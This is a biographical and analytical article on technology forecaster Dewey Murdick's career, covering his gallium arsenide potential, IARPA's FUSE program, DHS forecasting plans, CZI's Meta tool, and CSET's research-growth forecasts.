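# Dewey Murdick: a career in technology forecasting, from IARPA to Georgetown's CSET

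## Training in physics and the FUSE program at IARPA

Dewey Murdick, a computational physicist, has spent most of his career developing ways to forecast technology. After early work as a programmer and an Army analyst, he ran research programs at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US intelligence agencies. He then served as chief analytics officer and deputy chief scientist at the Department of Homeland Security, and later directed science analytics at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropy. In 2019 he became founding director of data science at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center, which he led from 2021 until September 2025. He is now a professor of the practice and senior fellow at the university, according to Georgetown University's *Dewey Murdick*.

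Murdick earned a bachelor's degree in physics at Andrews University and a doctorate in engineering physics at the University of Virginia. According to *Intel Community Operative Builds Electronic Crystal Ball*, a FedInsider profile from the early years of his main IARPA program, his doctoral advisor was the inventor Haydn Wadley and his dissertation was titled "Simulating the atomic assembly of gallium arsenide". He also wrote payroll and inventory systems in COBOL, a business programming language, and briefly taught elementary school. His first government job was as a scientific and technical analyst for the Army.

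### Gallium arsenide

Gallium arsenide is a semiconductor used in transistors, lasers, light-emitting diodes and solar cells. Manufacturers often grow it as a thin film by heating gallium and arsenic until they evaporate and letting the vapor settle on a crystal. The quality of the devices depends heavily on the structure of the growing surface. In *Analytic many-body potential for GaAs(001) homoepitaxy*, Fichthorn, Tiwary and colleagues (2011) wrote that the field still lacked quantitative knowledge of how growth conditions affect the atoms' behavior. Simulation is one way to get this knowledge.

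The simulation needs an interatomic potential, a formula that takes the positions of a set of atoms and returns their energy. How the energy changes as an atom moves determines the force on that atom. A molecular dynamics program uses these forces to move every atom a tiny step, then recalculates the energy and repeats. Quantum-mechanical calculations would give better forces, but they take so much computing time that researchers can only run them on small systems. Bonds also break and form constantly as a film grows. In *Analytic bond-order potentials for modelling the growth of semiconductor thin films*, a review Murdick co-wrote, Drautz, Zhou and colleagues (2007) therefore called for a formula that can handle changing bonds and still run fast enough for thousands or millions of atoms.

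The usual approach gives each pair of atoms a repulsion and an attraction, and multiplies the attraction by a factor called the bond order:

energy of a pair = repulsion − (bond order × attraction)

The bond order shrinks as an atom gains neighbors, because sharing its electrons among more bonds weakens each one. In the popular Tersoff potentials, researchers choose a convenient mathematical form for this factor and fit its constants. In a 2006 paper in *Physical Review B*, Murdick, Wadley, Xiaowang Zhou and three colleagues instead derived the factor from tight-binding theory, a simplified quantum description of shared electrons. They kept the first two levels of the resulting expansion, which gave them separate terms for the primary (sigma) bonds, whose electrons sit on the line between two atoms, and the secondary (pi) bonds, whose electrons sit to either side of it. Their potential still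 required fitting and has 56 parameters.

The researchers checked its predictions against independent estimates for clusters of two, three and four atoms and for crystal lattices with 4 to 12 neighbors per atom. They also tested point defects, melting and surfaces. According to the abstract, which the US standards agency NIST includes in its repository of potentials, the trends in structure and binding energy generally matched experiments and first-principles calculations.

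Surfaces were the hard part to model. The outermost atoms of a crystal shift into a new repeating pattern, and the most stable pattern depends on how much arsenic the vapor holds. A rival potential from 2002 described arsenic-rich surfaces poorly, as its developers had admitted. Murdick's group reported good results for those surfaces, but they were partly due to an added term. Five years later, a review by Fichthorn and colleagues pointed out that Murdick's potential on its own, like every other potential in the comparison, predicts the wrong stable patterns at both the gallium-rich and the arsenic-rich end. The predictions come close to the quantum calculations only when users add an "electron counting" term, which Zhou and co-workers had built to track how electrons rearrange among surface bonds. With that term, Murdick's potential gets even the most arsenic-rich pattern right.

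Other people have since used the formula for problems unrelated to growing films. Sandia National Laboratories was studying how neutrons damage gallium arsenide electronics. Foiles (2009), in *Molecular Dynamics Simulations of Displacement Cascades in GaAs*, chose Murdick's potential because it represented point defects better than its competitors. He noted that it had trouble with extra arsenic atoms wedged into the lattice and needed at least ten times as much computing time as Tersoff formulas. The first code ran on a single processor and could handle only a few hundred atoms, while Sandia's parallel version, written for the simulation program LAMMPS, handled 13.8 million. Using that version, Foiles (2011), in *Comparison of Binary Collision Approximation and Molecular Dynamics for Displacement Cascades*, found that lasting damage begins when a struck atom recoils with 11 electronvolts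 of energy. Most experiments put the figure at 9 or 10, so the result was reasonably close for a quantity outside the formula's original tests.

NIST's repository now includes the LAMMPS file, and the OpenKIM library archived it for reuse in 2021 as *LAMMPS BOP potential for the Ga-As system* (Murdick, Zhou and colleagues). The file fails one of OpenKIM's informational checks, which tests whether the energy of two atoms varies smoothly as they move apart.

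### The problem behind FUSE

Murdick's main project at IARPA was Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE), an attempt to make computers find emerging technologies by reading the world's scientific papers and patents. An interatomic potential can be checked against a more accurate quantum calculation or a laboratory measurement, but FUSE had no such reference. *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition* (Murdick, 2010) laid out the plan for the program in slides for prospective contractors on June 17, 2010.

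Analysts looking for new technologies at the time would choose a field, search it for key phrases, consult experts, and then move on to the next field. Each field could take months. Analysts typically worked from perhaps ten thousand bibliographic records when they could have had ten million full texts. They also missed connections between fields and left no record of their work that others could audit. The big indexes held around 55 million publications in English alone, plus 8 million patents in Japanese. Murdick wanted a system that covered all of the literature, updated every month, and processed every field in 24 hours.

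Apart from speed, the complaint was that search engines work for people who can name what they want. "But what if you don't know what you're looking for?" Murdick asked FedInsider. A specialist in disk drives can read the disk drive literature and make a fair guess at what comes next, but an analyst who has to watch the whole world for threats to national security has no comparable literature to read.

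To automate the search, Murdick first had to define what to look for. In the slides, he defined technical emergence as the process by which people discover or invent a technical capability, and explore, adopt, apply and spread it. He used "technical capability" to mean knowledge that people have ordered into testable laws and theories and can put to use, whether in an algorithm or in a physical device.

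Both definitions concern the real world, which software can't observe by analyzing papers, so Murdick gave each one a counterpart in the literature. A "technical area" is a set of at least a hundred related documents, often far more, that follows one concept as it changes over time. An indicator is a sign of emergence that software can measure in those documents. This approach relies on the hypothesis that emergence leaves discernible traces in the public literature, which appears on IARPA's early page on the project, *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) Program*. The hypothesis is plausible for academic science, but less so for companies and military laboratories that have reasons not to publish.

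### From full text to a ranked queue

Murdick's main worked example was the DNA microarray, a device that measures the activity of many genes at once. In June 1989 two inventors, Read and Pirrung, filed a patent application for the underlying method. A paper in *Science* followed in February 1991. Affymetrix won grants from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy in 1992. The first academic papers exploring applications appeared in 1993, and Affymetrix released its GeneChip in 1994. By 2002 researchers had a common standard for sharing microarray data.

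How would a machine have noticed? The pipeline has five steps.

The software first analyzes each document on its own. It reads the full text, sorts sentences and sections by function (background, goal, method, result, acknowledgment), and extracts people, organizations, places, dates and expressions of approval or doubt. Murdick called these observables. For microarrays, they would include the synthesis method in the 1991 paper and the names of funding agencies in the acknowledgments of later papers. A database of titles and abstracts would miss most of this, so the plan required full text.

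Next, the software combines observables across related documents into features. A feature might be a recurring concept or a group of coauthors. Murdick's slides include a map of who wrote with whom in the first 130 microarray papers.

Each feature forms a curve over time. The third step reduces the curve to a few landmarks, such as an inflection point, a maximum or a plateau. FUSE would also build a library of landmark sequences that tend to accompany emergence, so that the software could look for them elsewhere. On Murdick's chart of microarray papers and patents from 1987 to 2009, the early years are labeled "trigger", and the later ones show maturation and then various degrees of application.

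Those labels match the questions in the fourth step, which are whether there is confirmed evidence of a new capability or of something that set it off, whether the capability is maturing and having an impact, and whether people are applying it. Statistical models turn the landmarks into a score for each indicator. The slides describe this as estimating "conditional probability (i.e., causality)", which overstates what the models do. A conditional probability measures how often emergence follows a given pattern, which is enough for deciding what to read first, but a pattern can come before emergence without causing it.

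Finally, the software ranks the technical areas by score and puts the highest in a queue. It updates the ranking as new literature arrives. An analyst can pick an item from the queue and follow the evidence back to the documents. Murdick insisted that the tool offer this way to understand its "black boxes".

Microarrays also showed why searching within one field would not be enough. Papers on them spread through biochemistry, genetics, oncology, computer science and statistics, and the capability came from combining work in these fields. Murdick called this co-emergence and left it for the last phase of the program. Genetic algorithms, which solve problems by imitating natural selection, were a simpler case. They developed in one field and then spread to others, with uses from chip design to airport scheduling. But the first articles on algorithms of this kind, published in the 1950s and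 1960s, drew little follow-up, and the first international conference wasn't held until 1985. A FUSE system running in the 1960s might have found the trigger two decades before the other signs of emergence appeared.

Murdick could pick both examples because he knew how they had turned out. The evaluation plan partly allowed for this hindsight, since IARPA would supply case studies of technologies that had failed to emerge as well as ones that had succeeded. Murdick told FedInsider that, instead of making predictions, researchers would start by taking a known success, such as flash memory, and seeing whether a model could detect it from literature published before the product took off.

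### Targets and results

Murdick set the targets in the June 2010 slides before IARPA had hired anyone. The main measure was the share of top-ranked areas that experts would mark "High Priority for Review", which Murdick explained as "worth looking at". The first 18 months had no target percentage, because the teams had to find out whether full text helped at all. The share was to exceed 60% after another 15 months, and 80% after 15 more. In the last 12 months, on the harder problem of co-emergence, it was to exceed 70%. Experts were to reject fewer than 20% of the top items as irrelevant or badly supported. The finished system was to process a month of new papers and patents, for every technical area, in under 24 hours of computing.

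The main measure was somewhat circular. IARPA wanted FUSE because expert judgment was slow and hard to audit, but it used expert judgment to test the systems. A system that filled its queue with topics the experts already found exciting would have scored well without showing them anything new. The plan also called for IARPA to check where each system ranked a control group of known cases, add noise to the data, and remove the full-text features to learn how much they contributed.

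The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), IARPA's parent body, announced the contracts on September 27, 2011. According to ODNI's *IARPA Launches New Program to Enable the Rapid Discovery* (2011), the four lead contractors, each heading a team, were BAE Systems, Columbia University, Raytheon BBN Technologies and SRI International. BAE's team included linguists from New York University and Brandeis, the patent specialists 1790 Analytics, and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, which received $510,000 for its first phase. Rensselaer's job was to make the system's reasoning visible to users, according to the institute's *Scientists Utilizing New Funding To Develop Computers* (2012). If the software treated a paper as credible because a reputable publisher had issued it, for instance, a user should be able to see that reason and question it.

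The program changed over time. The early plan was to rank groups of full-text documents in English and at least two other languages. A later IARPA page, *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE)*, describes a system that ranks technical terms in English and Chinese, and it no longer lists BAE as a prime contractor. Murdick later described both approaches in *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020). According to the paper, FUSE ran through 2017 and aimed to forecast two to five years ahead. Some of its methods ranked groups of documents and compared the ranking with expert opinion. Others ranked terms within a defined area and compared the ranking with how often authors went on to use them.

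The second test is better because anyone can count how often a term appears, without having to trust a panel. But it is also narrower, because a phrase can catch on in a field without any new capability behind it. Looking only "within a defined area" also gives up part of the original goal of finding areas that nobody had thought to define.

It is hard to tell whether FUSE met its percentage targets. IARPA's later page lists the contractors, the research topics and some press coverage but gives no scores, so the 60, 80 and 70 percent figures show only what Murdick asked for.

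*Topics Emerged in the Biomedical Field and Their Characteristics* (2021), a study from outside the program, credits FUSE with raising interest in predicting emerging topics, and its participants and their collaborators with many new methods, especially ones that work on text. One participating group wrote a script that scores emergence within a chosen topic and presented it in *An indicator of technical emergence*. A later IARPA tournament for forecasting science and technology "directly leverages" the achievements of FUSE, according to IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)*.

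FUSE had less to show for its conceptual work. Murdick had told FedInsider that the first of the program's three lines of inquiry was to establish what it means for a technology to emerge. Six years after the launch, *A Bibliometric Model for Identifying Emerging Research Topics* (2017) still found the definition of emergence ambiguous and the links between the concept and the proposed indicators poorly established. This criticism applies to the whole field, including FUSE, and to the connection that the 2010 slides had tried to make between the real world and the literature.

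By August 2015, Jason Matheny, an economist who had joined IARPA in 2009, was managing FUSE in Murdick's place. Rob Rahmer later took over from Matheny.

### The Office for Anticipating Surprise

FUSE started in IARPA's Office of Incisive Analysis. Georgetown's biography and CSET's *Dewey Murdick* both credit Murdick with also having "co-founded an office in anticipatory intelligence" at the agency, but don't name it. Its official name was the Office for Anticipating Surprise, which ODNI's *What We Do* lists as one of four offices at IARPA. Rahmer, who worked there, calls it the Office for Anticipatory Intelligence in a podcast interview, IARPA's *High-Risk/High-Payoff Part 1*, and recalls that the agency had three offices before it.

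The founding date is less clear. The office existed by January 15, 2015, when IARPA (2015) invited research proposals on its behalf. ODNI (2015) still called it "new" that August, when announcing the promotion of its director, Matheny, to head of IARPA. C4ISRNET's *IARPA's high-stakes intelligence experiment* (2015) placed the launch "in the past few years". None of these documents gives an exact founding date or Murdick's title. The January invitation lists Murdick and Matheny as its two contacts without giving their positions. According to an older biography, IDGA's *Dr Dewey Murdick*, Murdick led program managers as well as programs. This evidence is consistent with a senior post under Matheny but does not prove that he held one.

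Anticipatory intelligence is intelligence work that forecasts events and scores the forecasts against what happens. In *Anticipatory Intelligence*, IARPA required each program to forecast well-defined events (who, what, when, where and how) and to measure its lead time, accuracy, false alarms and misses against real events. This is a stricter standard than the one FUSE began with. The 2015 invitation asked for ideas on subjects including the spread of technical innovations, new kinds of cyberattack, pandemics, and signs that a foreign government was changing its policy on weapons of mass destruction. Most projects were to last no more than 12 months.

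Rahmer's own program, which tried to forecast cyberattacks, is an example of the standard in practice. He credits Matheny and Murdick with coaching him through the pitch and teaching him how to manage researchers' expectations and report results. The program later lost access to some of the data on actual attacks, which it needed to score its forecasts. Because of this, and because some results were already below target, Rahmer recommended closing it.

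As director of IARPA, Matheny abolished the office along with all the agency's others to flatten its structure. A later director, Catherine Marsh, created two new offices, one for analysis and one for collection.

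## Analytics at Homeland Security and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative

Murdick moved from IARPA to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) between January 2015, when IARPA still listed him as a contact, and January 2016, the date of the slides with his plans for forecasting at the department. He worked in its Science and Technology Directorate as Chief Analytics Officer and Deputy Chief Scientist. His biographies list both titles without dates, so he may have held them together or one after the other.

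The directorate is the main research and development organization in DHS. It runs laboratories and pays other agencies, national laboratories, universities and companies to do research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DHS S&T Directorate*. *Testimony of Reginald Brothers* (2016) describes projects including a carry-on baggage scanner with fewer false alarms, a sensor to help Coast Guard aircraft find people in the water, and a tool for planning hurricane evacuations. Brothers, who ran the directorate as under secretary, also told senators that DHS depends on commercial products far more than the Department of Defense does. The directorate therefore tries to influence what companies develop as well as paying for its own projects.

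Murdick put the research budget at $400 to $450 million, probably referring to the part of the directorate's budget called "Research, Development, and Innovation." Brothers requested $436.9 million for that part in 2017, a cut of $17.4 million, which implies about $454 million in 2016. The directorate's whole budget was $786.9 million in fiscal year 2016, but that included running laboratories and helping the department with major purchases.

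As Deputy Chief Scientist, Murdick would have belonged to the Office of the Chief Scientist. In December 2020, the DHS Science and Technology Directorate's *Office of the Chief Scientist* listed a group within that office called Decision Support Analytics, whose job was to make the directorate's decisions faster and better. The group closely matches the analytics post, although the page dates from well after Murdick left. According to an OECD speaker biography, he led the analysis of the research portfolio and advised on the development of forecasting systems.

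### Data for a research portfolio

The January 2016 slides proposed using data to help managers decide which projects to start, which to stop, and how to shift money among the others. The 2017 request included $87.4 million for first responders and disaster resilience, $71 million for cybersecurity and information analytics, $65.7 million for counterterrorism and $56 million for border security. Moving money between these areas means comparing projects that have no common measure of success.

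Many of the directorate's new tasks at the time were responses to past events. After the department's inspector general ran undercover tests of airport screening in 2015, the Secretary of Homeland Security asked the directorate to evaluate the whole screening process. After the San Bernardino attack that December, the directorate began testing software that checked the social media of refugees and fiancé visa applicants. It also took on a government-wide effort to counter drones. Brothers told the senators that it was hard to predict how much such work would cost. A good forecast could have given managers time to start a project before the emergency.

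It was less clear who would act on the forecast. In August 2015 the Secretary had set up teams to identify gaps in the department's technology and coordinate research to close them. The directorate led the effort, but senior officials from the department's operating agencies chaired the teams, which covered aviation security, biological threats, counterterrorism, border security and cybersecurity. Brothers expected the teams to become the main way of setting research priorities. An analyst in the directorate with an excellent forecast could still have to persuade a team led by another agency's official. Murdick's plan to build prototypes with the operating agencies makes sense, since they would have to use the results.

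The department's data was another obstacle. *An Analytic Inventory of DHS Headquarters Business Processes* (Wenger, Koehler and Willis, 2019) examined four headquarters offices that handle strategy, requirements, major purchases and budgets. Most of their information was in written documents, which analysts had to read and assess one at a time. A single analyst typically did each analysis, which made it hard for others to repeat. The four offices were outside Murdick's directorate, but they helped turn the department's priorities into programs, and a portfolio system would probably have needed some of their data.

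### Rules for usable forecasts

Murdick's slides also set rules for making usable forecasts. The first is to name the decision and the person who makes it. These determine how early a warning must come and how many false alarms are tolerable. An official deciding whether to read a report can accept many false alarms, but one deciding whether to cancel a project can't.

The event also needs a precise definition. To take an invented example, "A drone will close a major US airport for at least an hour before the end of next year" can clearly turn out wrong, provided that the forecaster has also specified which airports count as major. "Drones will become a greater threat" is too vague for that. This requirement is closer to the standard of IARPA's anticipatory intelligence office than to the expert ratings planned for FUSE.

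Next, forecasters should find the base rate, which is how often the event happens in general, before considering any specific warning sign. They should then record every warning and outcome, including false alarms and events nobody warned about, because people otherwise tend to remember the successes. Finally, forecasters should keep score.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. But if an event happens 1% of the time, a forecaster who always gives this base rate will average about 0.01. That score looks very good but takes no skill at predicting which cases will be real. A forecasting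 system has to beat it to improve on the base rate alone.

### The IARPA results

To show that this kind of forecasting was possible, Murdick cited results as of February 2015 from three IARPA programs: Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), Open Source Indicators (OSI) and Forecasting Science and Technology (ForeST). He reported the lead time, accuracy and number of cases for each.

The ACE program combined many people's judgments about geopolitical events. OSI searched public data for signs of coming events. *User Interfaces for an Open Source Indicators Forecasting System* describes one of its systems, EMBERS, which used news, blogs, tweets, economic indicators and search trends to forecast events such as disease outbreaks. ForeST collected many experts' forecasts of when science and technology would reach particular milestones. Its tournament, SciCast, was the largest of its kind in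 the world, according to FedScoop.

All three figures are necessary because each can mislead without the others. An accurate forecast is of little use if it arrives the day before the event, and a long lead time is worthless if the forecast is usually wrong. The number of cases shows how far luck could explain the accuracy. If a forecaster gets 9 out of 10 cases right, the long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. With 900 right out of 1,000, the range narrows to about 88 to 92%. (This assumes that the cases are independent, which forecasts about the same crisis often aren't.)

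The results supported the claim that researchers could make forecasts and score them. They were weaker evidence for using forecasts to manage a research portfolio, because a correct forecast of an outbreak doesn't show which vaccine project to fund. ForeST was the most relevant to the directorate's problem, but even an accurate date for a technical milestone doesn't settle whether the government should pay to reach it.

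The timescales also differed. Sylak-Glassman, Williams and Gupta (2016) found in *Current and Potential Use of Technology Forecasting Tools in the Federal Government* that agencies looking 5 to 20 years ahead mainly used forecasts to decide what to fund. A forecaster who predicts disease outbreaks can collect hundreds of scored cases in a few years, but one who predicts whether a research project will prove useful may wait a decade for a single outcome, by which time the managers and the budget will have changed. Those longer forecasts can still be scored, but only by using intermediate events, such as whether a prototype passes a test by a certain date.

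### Why base rates matter

The numbers in this example don't come from any of the programs. Suppose a system examines 10,000 cases, of which 100 are real events. It catches 80% of the real events and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other cases.

| | Real event | No event | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alarm | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| No alarm | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

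Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or about 14%, are right. Most are wrong because the 5% rate applies to a group 99 times as large as the group the 80% rate applies to. The system sounds better than it is because 80% is high and 5% is low.

Overall accuracy is even more misleading here. The system is right in 9,485 cases, so it is about 95% accurate. A system that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate but miss every event.

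If the base rate were 10% instead of 1%, the same system would produce 800 true alarms and 450 false ones, so 64% of its alarms would be correct. A developer therefore can't expect the share of correct alarms in a test with many real events to hold in daily use, where real events are rare.

A 14% success rate may still be useful. Investigating the 575 alarms will uncover 80 of the 100 events, compared with about six for 575 random cases. The system is well worth using if each check takes ten minutes, but it will waste most of the budget if each alarm starts a new research project. To make half of the alarms right without missing any more events, the developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.8%.

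### What happened to the prototypes

There is no public evidence that DHS built or used the prototypes in Murdick's slides. The directorate's later description of the Office of the Chief Scientist covers its analytics, strategic planning and rapid response work but doesn't mention the prototypes. Murdick's OECD biography mentions advising on "forecasting system development", which suggests that some work took place, but it doesn't identify a system or a user. Agencies don't always publish information about internal tools, so the prototypes may have existed.

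The department stayed interested in the subject. In May 2016 it was working with a group of national security agencies on horizon scanning, the systematic search for new technologies or threats before people widely notice them. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Big Data to Forecast Threats Before They Happen* (2016), the head of the directorate's advanced research agency gave the keynote at the group's third meeting. The group had not yet agreed on the metrics and standards it needed to compare forecasts from different agencies.

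For an IARPA study, Sylak-Glassman and colleagues interviewed potential users of forecasting tools at eleven government agencies and offices, though not at DHS. The staff distrusted automated tools and wanted analysts to interpret the output before it reached a decision-maker. Murdick's rules could have addressed some of this distrust by giving users a record of how often a tool had been right. But the staff needed help keeping track of current technology more than they needed predictions, because they were already struggling with the volume of new information.

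Wenger and colleagues found similar problems at DHS headquarters three years after the slides. Predictions there often weren't reliable enough to support strategic and operational decisions, and analysts sometimes couldn't check whether the predictions were valid. Recording warnings and outcomes would have let them do so. The study didn't evaluate Murdick's work, so it can't show whether his group followed the rules, but it suggests that the rules hadn't become normal practice in the headquarters offices.

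### Meta and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative

Murdick next became Director of Science Analytics at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI), the philanthropy that Priscilla Chan and Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg started in 2015. His biographies give no dates for this job either. In January 2017 the entrepreneur Sam Molyneux said Murdick still worked at DHS, and Murdick joined CSET in 2019, so he probably spent about two years at CZI at most.

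The job included work on Meta, a tool for finding scientific papers. Molyneux and his sister Amy had founded its developer in Toronto in 2010. The company was unrelated to Facebook's parent, which took the name Meta in 2021. CZI announced on January 23, 2017 that it had agreed to buy the company. In *CZI to Boost Scientific Research with AI-powered Meta*, MacGregor (2017) promised to make the tool free for all researchers. Biomedical scientists were publishing more than 4,000 papers a day, and Meta would help them find the important ones and possibly predict where their field was going.

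Murdick had links to Meta before he joined the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which bought the company. Meta's founder, Molyneux, thanked him by name as an adviser in *Meta + The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative*, and also thanked IARPA and SRI International. Murdick had started IARPA's FUSE program, and SRI had led one of its teams. Meta had turned research from that program into a commercial product that was supposed to identify emerging discoveries years in advance.

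Meta gave individual biomedical scientists feeds of new research relevant to their work, whereas FUSE was for intelligence analysts. To build these feeds, Meta's software tracked diseases, genes, proteins, techniques, researchers and journals across the literature, including all of PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and bioRxiv, where biologists post papers before peer review.

According to Molyneux, the company also used neural networks to project each new paper's future impact from hundreds of signals, with "striking accuracy". His letter gives no accuracy figure, measurement period or definition of impact, so by the rules in Murdick's DHS slides the claim isn't yet usable. The base rate also matters, because if few papers become influential, a model can be right about most papers by predicting that none will.

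At CZI, Murdick led the development of metrics, data science, and machine-learning and statistical research for Meta and other science projects, according to IDGA. It is hard to tell what his team made, because public descriptions of Meta don't separate its work from that of the engineers and the original company. An undated CZI job advertisement, *Data Science Manager, Meta, Science*, describes a related group that studied how people used the product, how well it performed, and whether it sped up science. The last is the hardest to measure, because a count of users or clicks can show that scientists like a tool, but showing that they made discoveries sooner requires estimating what they would have found without it.

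On October 28, 2021, the day Facebook renamed itself Meta, CZI announced that it would close its Meta service. The service ended on March 31, 2022. A CZI spokesman said the organization was transferring Meta's assets to Facebook but gave no details of the deal, according to Vice's *Zuckerberg’s Foundation Kills ‘Meta’ Science Company on Day of Facebook Rebrand*. CZI said it was closing the service so that its technology staff could concentrate on infectious disease, imaging and single-cell biology, where it expected them to have more impact. Given the timing, Facebook's need for the name probably also played a part. Murdick had left more than two years earlier, and neither explanation depends on how well the tool worked.

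## Building data science at CSET, 2019 to 2021

Jason Matheny, the former director of IARPA, founded CSET in early 2019 with $55 million from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The center was to study how emerging technologies affect national security, beginning with artificial intelligence, and to give policymakers analysis they could use. Murdick joined as founding director of data science to build the datasets, software and staff behind that analysis. By June 2024, the data science and engineering team had 14 people out of a staff of more than 60, according to CSET's *Gauging impact with the Map of Science and bibliometrics* (2024).

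CSET soon funded another attempt at the problem Murdick had set in FUSE. Murdick and Klavans (2026) later wrote in *Keeping Pace with the Frontier* that none of the FUSE teams had fully met the program's accuracy requirements. Murdick wrote the new paper, *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research*, with Richard Klavans and Kevin Boyack of the company SciTech Strategies. He is the third author, and the clustering built on methods that the other two had already published. According to the paper, the hardest part of FUSE was finding a defensible way to measure performance. For instance, small counts distorted growth rates, and information from the future leaked into the teams' training data.

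### Sorting the literature into clusters

The researchers began by dividing all of science, so nobody had to choose a topic in advance. They took tens of millions of papers from Scopus, a commercial citation database, and treated each citation as a link. An algorithm sorted the papers into research clusters, with many links within them and few between them. The idea comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who thought researchers organize themselves around shared problems in communities of perhaps a hundred people. One person can work on several problems, so the method groups papers instead of people.

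The team used two maps. The older one started from papers published through 2012, and the researchers later assigned newer papers to its existing clusters, for a total of 38.7 million papers in 91,726 clusters. The newer map, from 2019, has 43.3 million papers in 104,677 clusters and uses a better algorithm.

The older map is more trustworthy for testing forecasts, though, because the researchers placed papers from 2013 and 2014 on it without using later citations. On the newer map, a 2014 paper's position depends partly on who cited it up to 2019, which a forecaster in 2014 couldn't have known.

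### What counts as exceptional growth

The paper measures growth in a cluster's share of all publications, because a cluster can gain papers every year simply because the database is growing. The formula compares the share three years after the forecast with the cluster's previous peak:

annual growth = (share in target year ÷ share in peak year)^(1 ÷ years between them)

Growth is exceptional if the result is above 1.08, or 8% a year. A cluster that is at its peak when the forecast is made has to increase its share by about 26% in three years. If it peaked two years earlier, it has to finish about 47% above that peak. Measuring from the peak keeps a cluster from qualifying just by recovering from a slump. In the paper's example, a cluster grew by 14.8% a year from 2014 to 2017 but by only 6.3% a year from its 2012 peak, so it didn't qualify.

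The 8% figure comes from business consulting, where 10% revenue growth is a traditional dividing line between markets. Total publications grow by about 2% a year, so 8% growth in a field's share of publications is roughly 10% growth in its number of papers. The 8% threshold is a convention and doesn't mark any particular change in a research field.

### A forecast from 2014

The researchers tested ten indicators and kept four. The first, "stage", is highest when a cluster is at its peak and falls each year after that. The second is how recent the cluster's papers are. The third is whether its authors have started citing newer work than they used to, which may mean that an old field has made a discovery. The fourth is the number of papers in the top 250 journals. Adding cluster size to these four hardly improved the model.

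A regression for yes-or-no outcomes supplied the weights:

score = 0.292 × stage + 0.473 × recency of papers + 0.100 × shift to newer references + 0.113 × papers in top journals

Each indicator is in standard deviations from that year's average. The top computing forecast for 2014 on the older map was a cluster on software-defined networking, in which a central program controls a network's equipment. The cluster was at its peak (3.47), its papers were extremely recent (5.03), its references had shifted only slightly (0.54), and it was well represented in top journals (3.12). The weighted values were 1.01, 2.38, 0.05 and 0.35, for a total score of 3.80. The cluster's share then grew by 45.9% a year and had roughly tripled by 2017.

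Eight of the top ten computing forecasts on that map were right, and the other two missed by a wide margin. Research on monitoring the power use of household appliances grew by 4.4% a year, and research on the energy efficiency of cellular networks shrank by 1%. The internet of things came tenth on the list but grew fastest, at 54.8% a year. The score only ranks how likely exceptional growth is, so users can't predict the size of the growth from it.

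Nearly two-thirds of the score for software-defined networking came from the recency of its papers. The method mostly detects momentum, so it works best on a field that is already growing quickly. It would have been less useful for spotting the DNA microarray, Murdick's earlier example from FUSE, because the first signs of that technology were one patent application and one paper in *Science*.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

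The paper uses the critical success index, a measure from weather forecasting:

critical success index = correct forecasts ÷ (correct forecasts + false alarms + missed events)

It leaves out the many clusters that the model correctly expected not to take off, which would inflate the score.

The benchmark was 25%, which the paper's preprint derives from a standard agreed during FUSE, under which a third of a system's top-ranked terms should prove prominent and the list should catch half of all prominent terms. If 100 clusters take off and a system names 150, it needs to get 50 right. That gives 50 hits, 100 false alarms and 50 misses, for a score of 50 ÷ (50 + 100 + 50), or 25%. Three-day forecasts of major storms score about the same. In his 2010 slides, Murdick had asked for 60 to 80% expert approval, which is a different test, so passing the 25% benchmark doesn't mean the method met those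 original targets.

The table gives the results for 2014 forecasts in clusters with at least 20 papers that year. "Right" is the share of forecasts that came true, and "caught" is the share of exceptional growth that the model predicted.

| Field | Older map: right | Older map: caught | Newer map: right | Newer map: caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Biochemistry | 42.1% | 62.2% | 37.5% | 55.9% |
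| Computing | 42.9% | 64.5% | 48.2% | 72.7% |
| Applied physics | 45.9% | 68.3% | 44.9% | 67.4% |
| Medicine | 35.4% | 51.3% | 39.8% | 59.0% |
| Infectious disease | 31.0% | 42.9% | 39.0% | 57.1% |
| Engineering | 33.9% | 50.3% | 37.4% | 55.7% |
| Sustainability | 30.7% | 45.5% | 27.8% | 41.7% |
| Basic physics | 35.7% | 50.0% | 24.0% | 35.3% |
| Civics (law, economics, politics) | 19.7% | 29.7% | 30.1% | 45.5% |

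Six of the nine fields met the benchmark on each map, but only five met it on both. The abstract also reports that ten of eleven computing disciplines passed, but that result comes from the newer map, which included future citations. On the older map, nine passed. Some of these disciplines had so few fast-growing clusters that one or two could decide the result. Statistics had six on each map. It passed on the older map, where four were identified, and failed on the newer one, where two were.

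The test was easier than real forecasting in two ways. The researchers set the number of forecasts at 1.5 times the number of clusters that actually took off, a number nobody knows in advance. They also fitted the weights to what happened after 2013 and 2014 on the older map, then tested the formula on 2014. With only four weights and about 160,000 cases, there was little room for overfitting, but a forecaster in 2014 would have had to wait until 2017 to calculate those weights.

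Still, the four-part score did better in 2013 than simply picking every larger cluster then at its peak. By the paper's counts, that simple rule would have been right 18% of the time and caught 82% of the exceptional growth, which gives it a critical success index of about 17%. The four-part score's index was above 25%.

### The paper's own criticisms

The paper acknowledges that neither map reached 25% in any year when clusters with fewer than 20 papers were included. Very small clusters are noisy, since growing from five papers to seven in three years is enough to count as exceptional. But new topics also start small, so leaving these clusters out means missing the earliest stage of emergence, the stage FUSE most aimed to detect.

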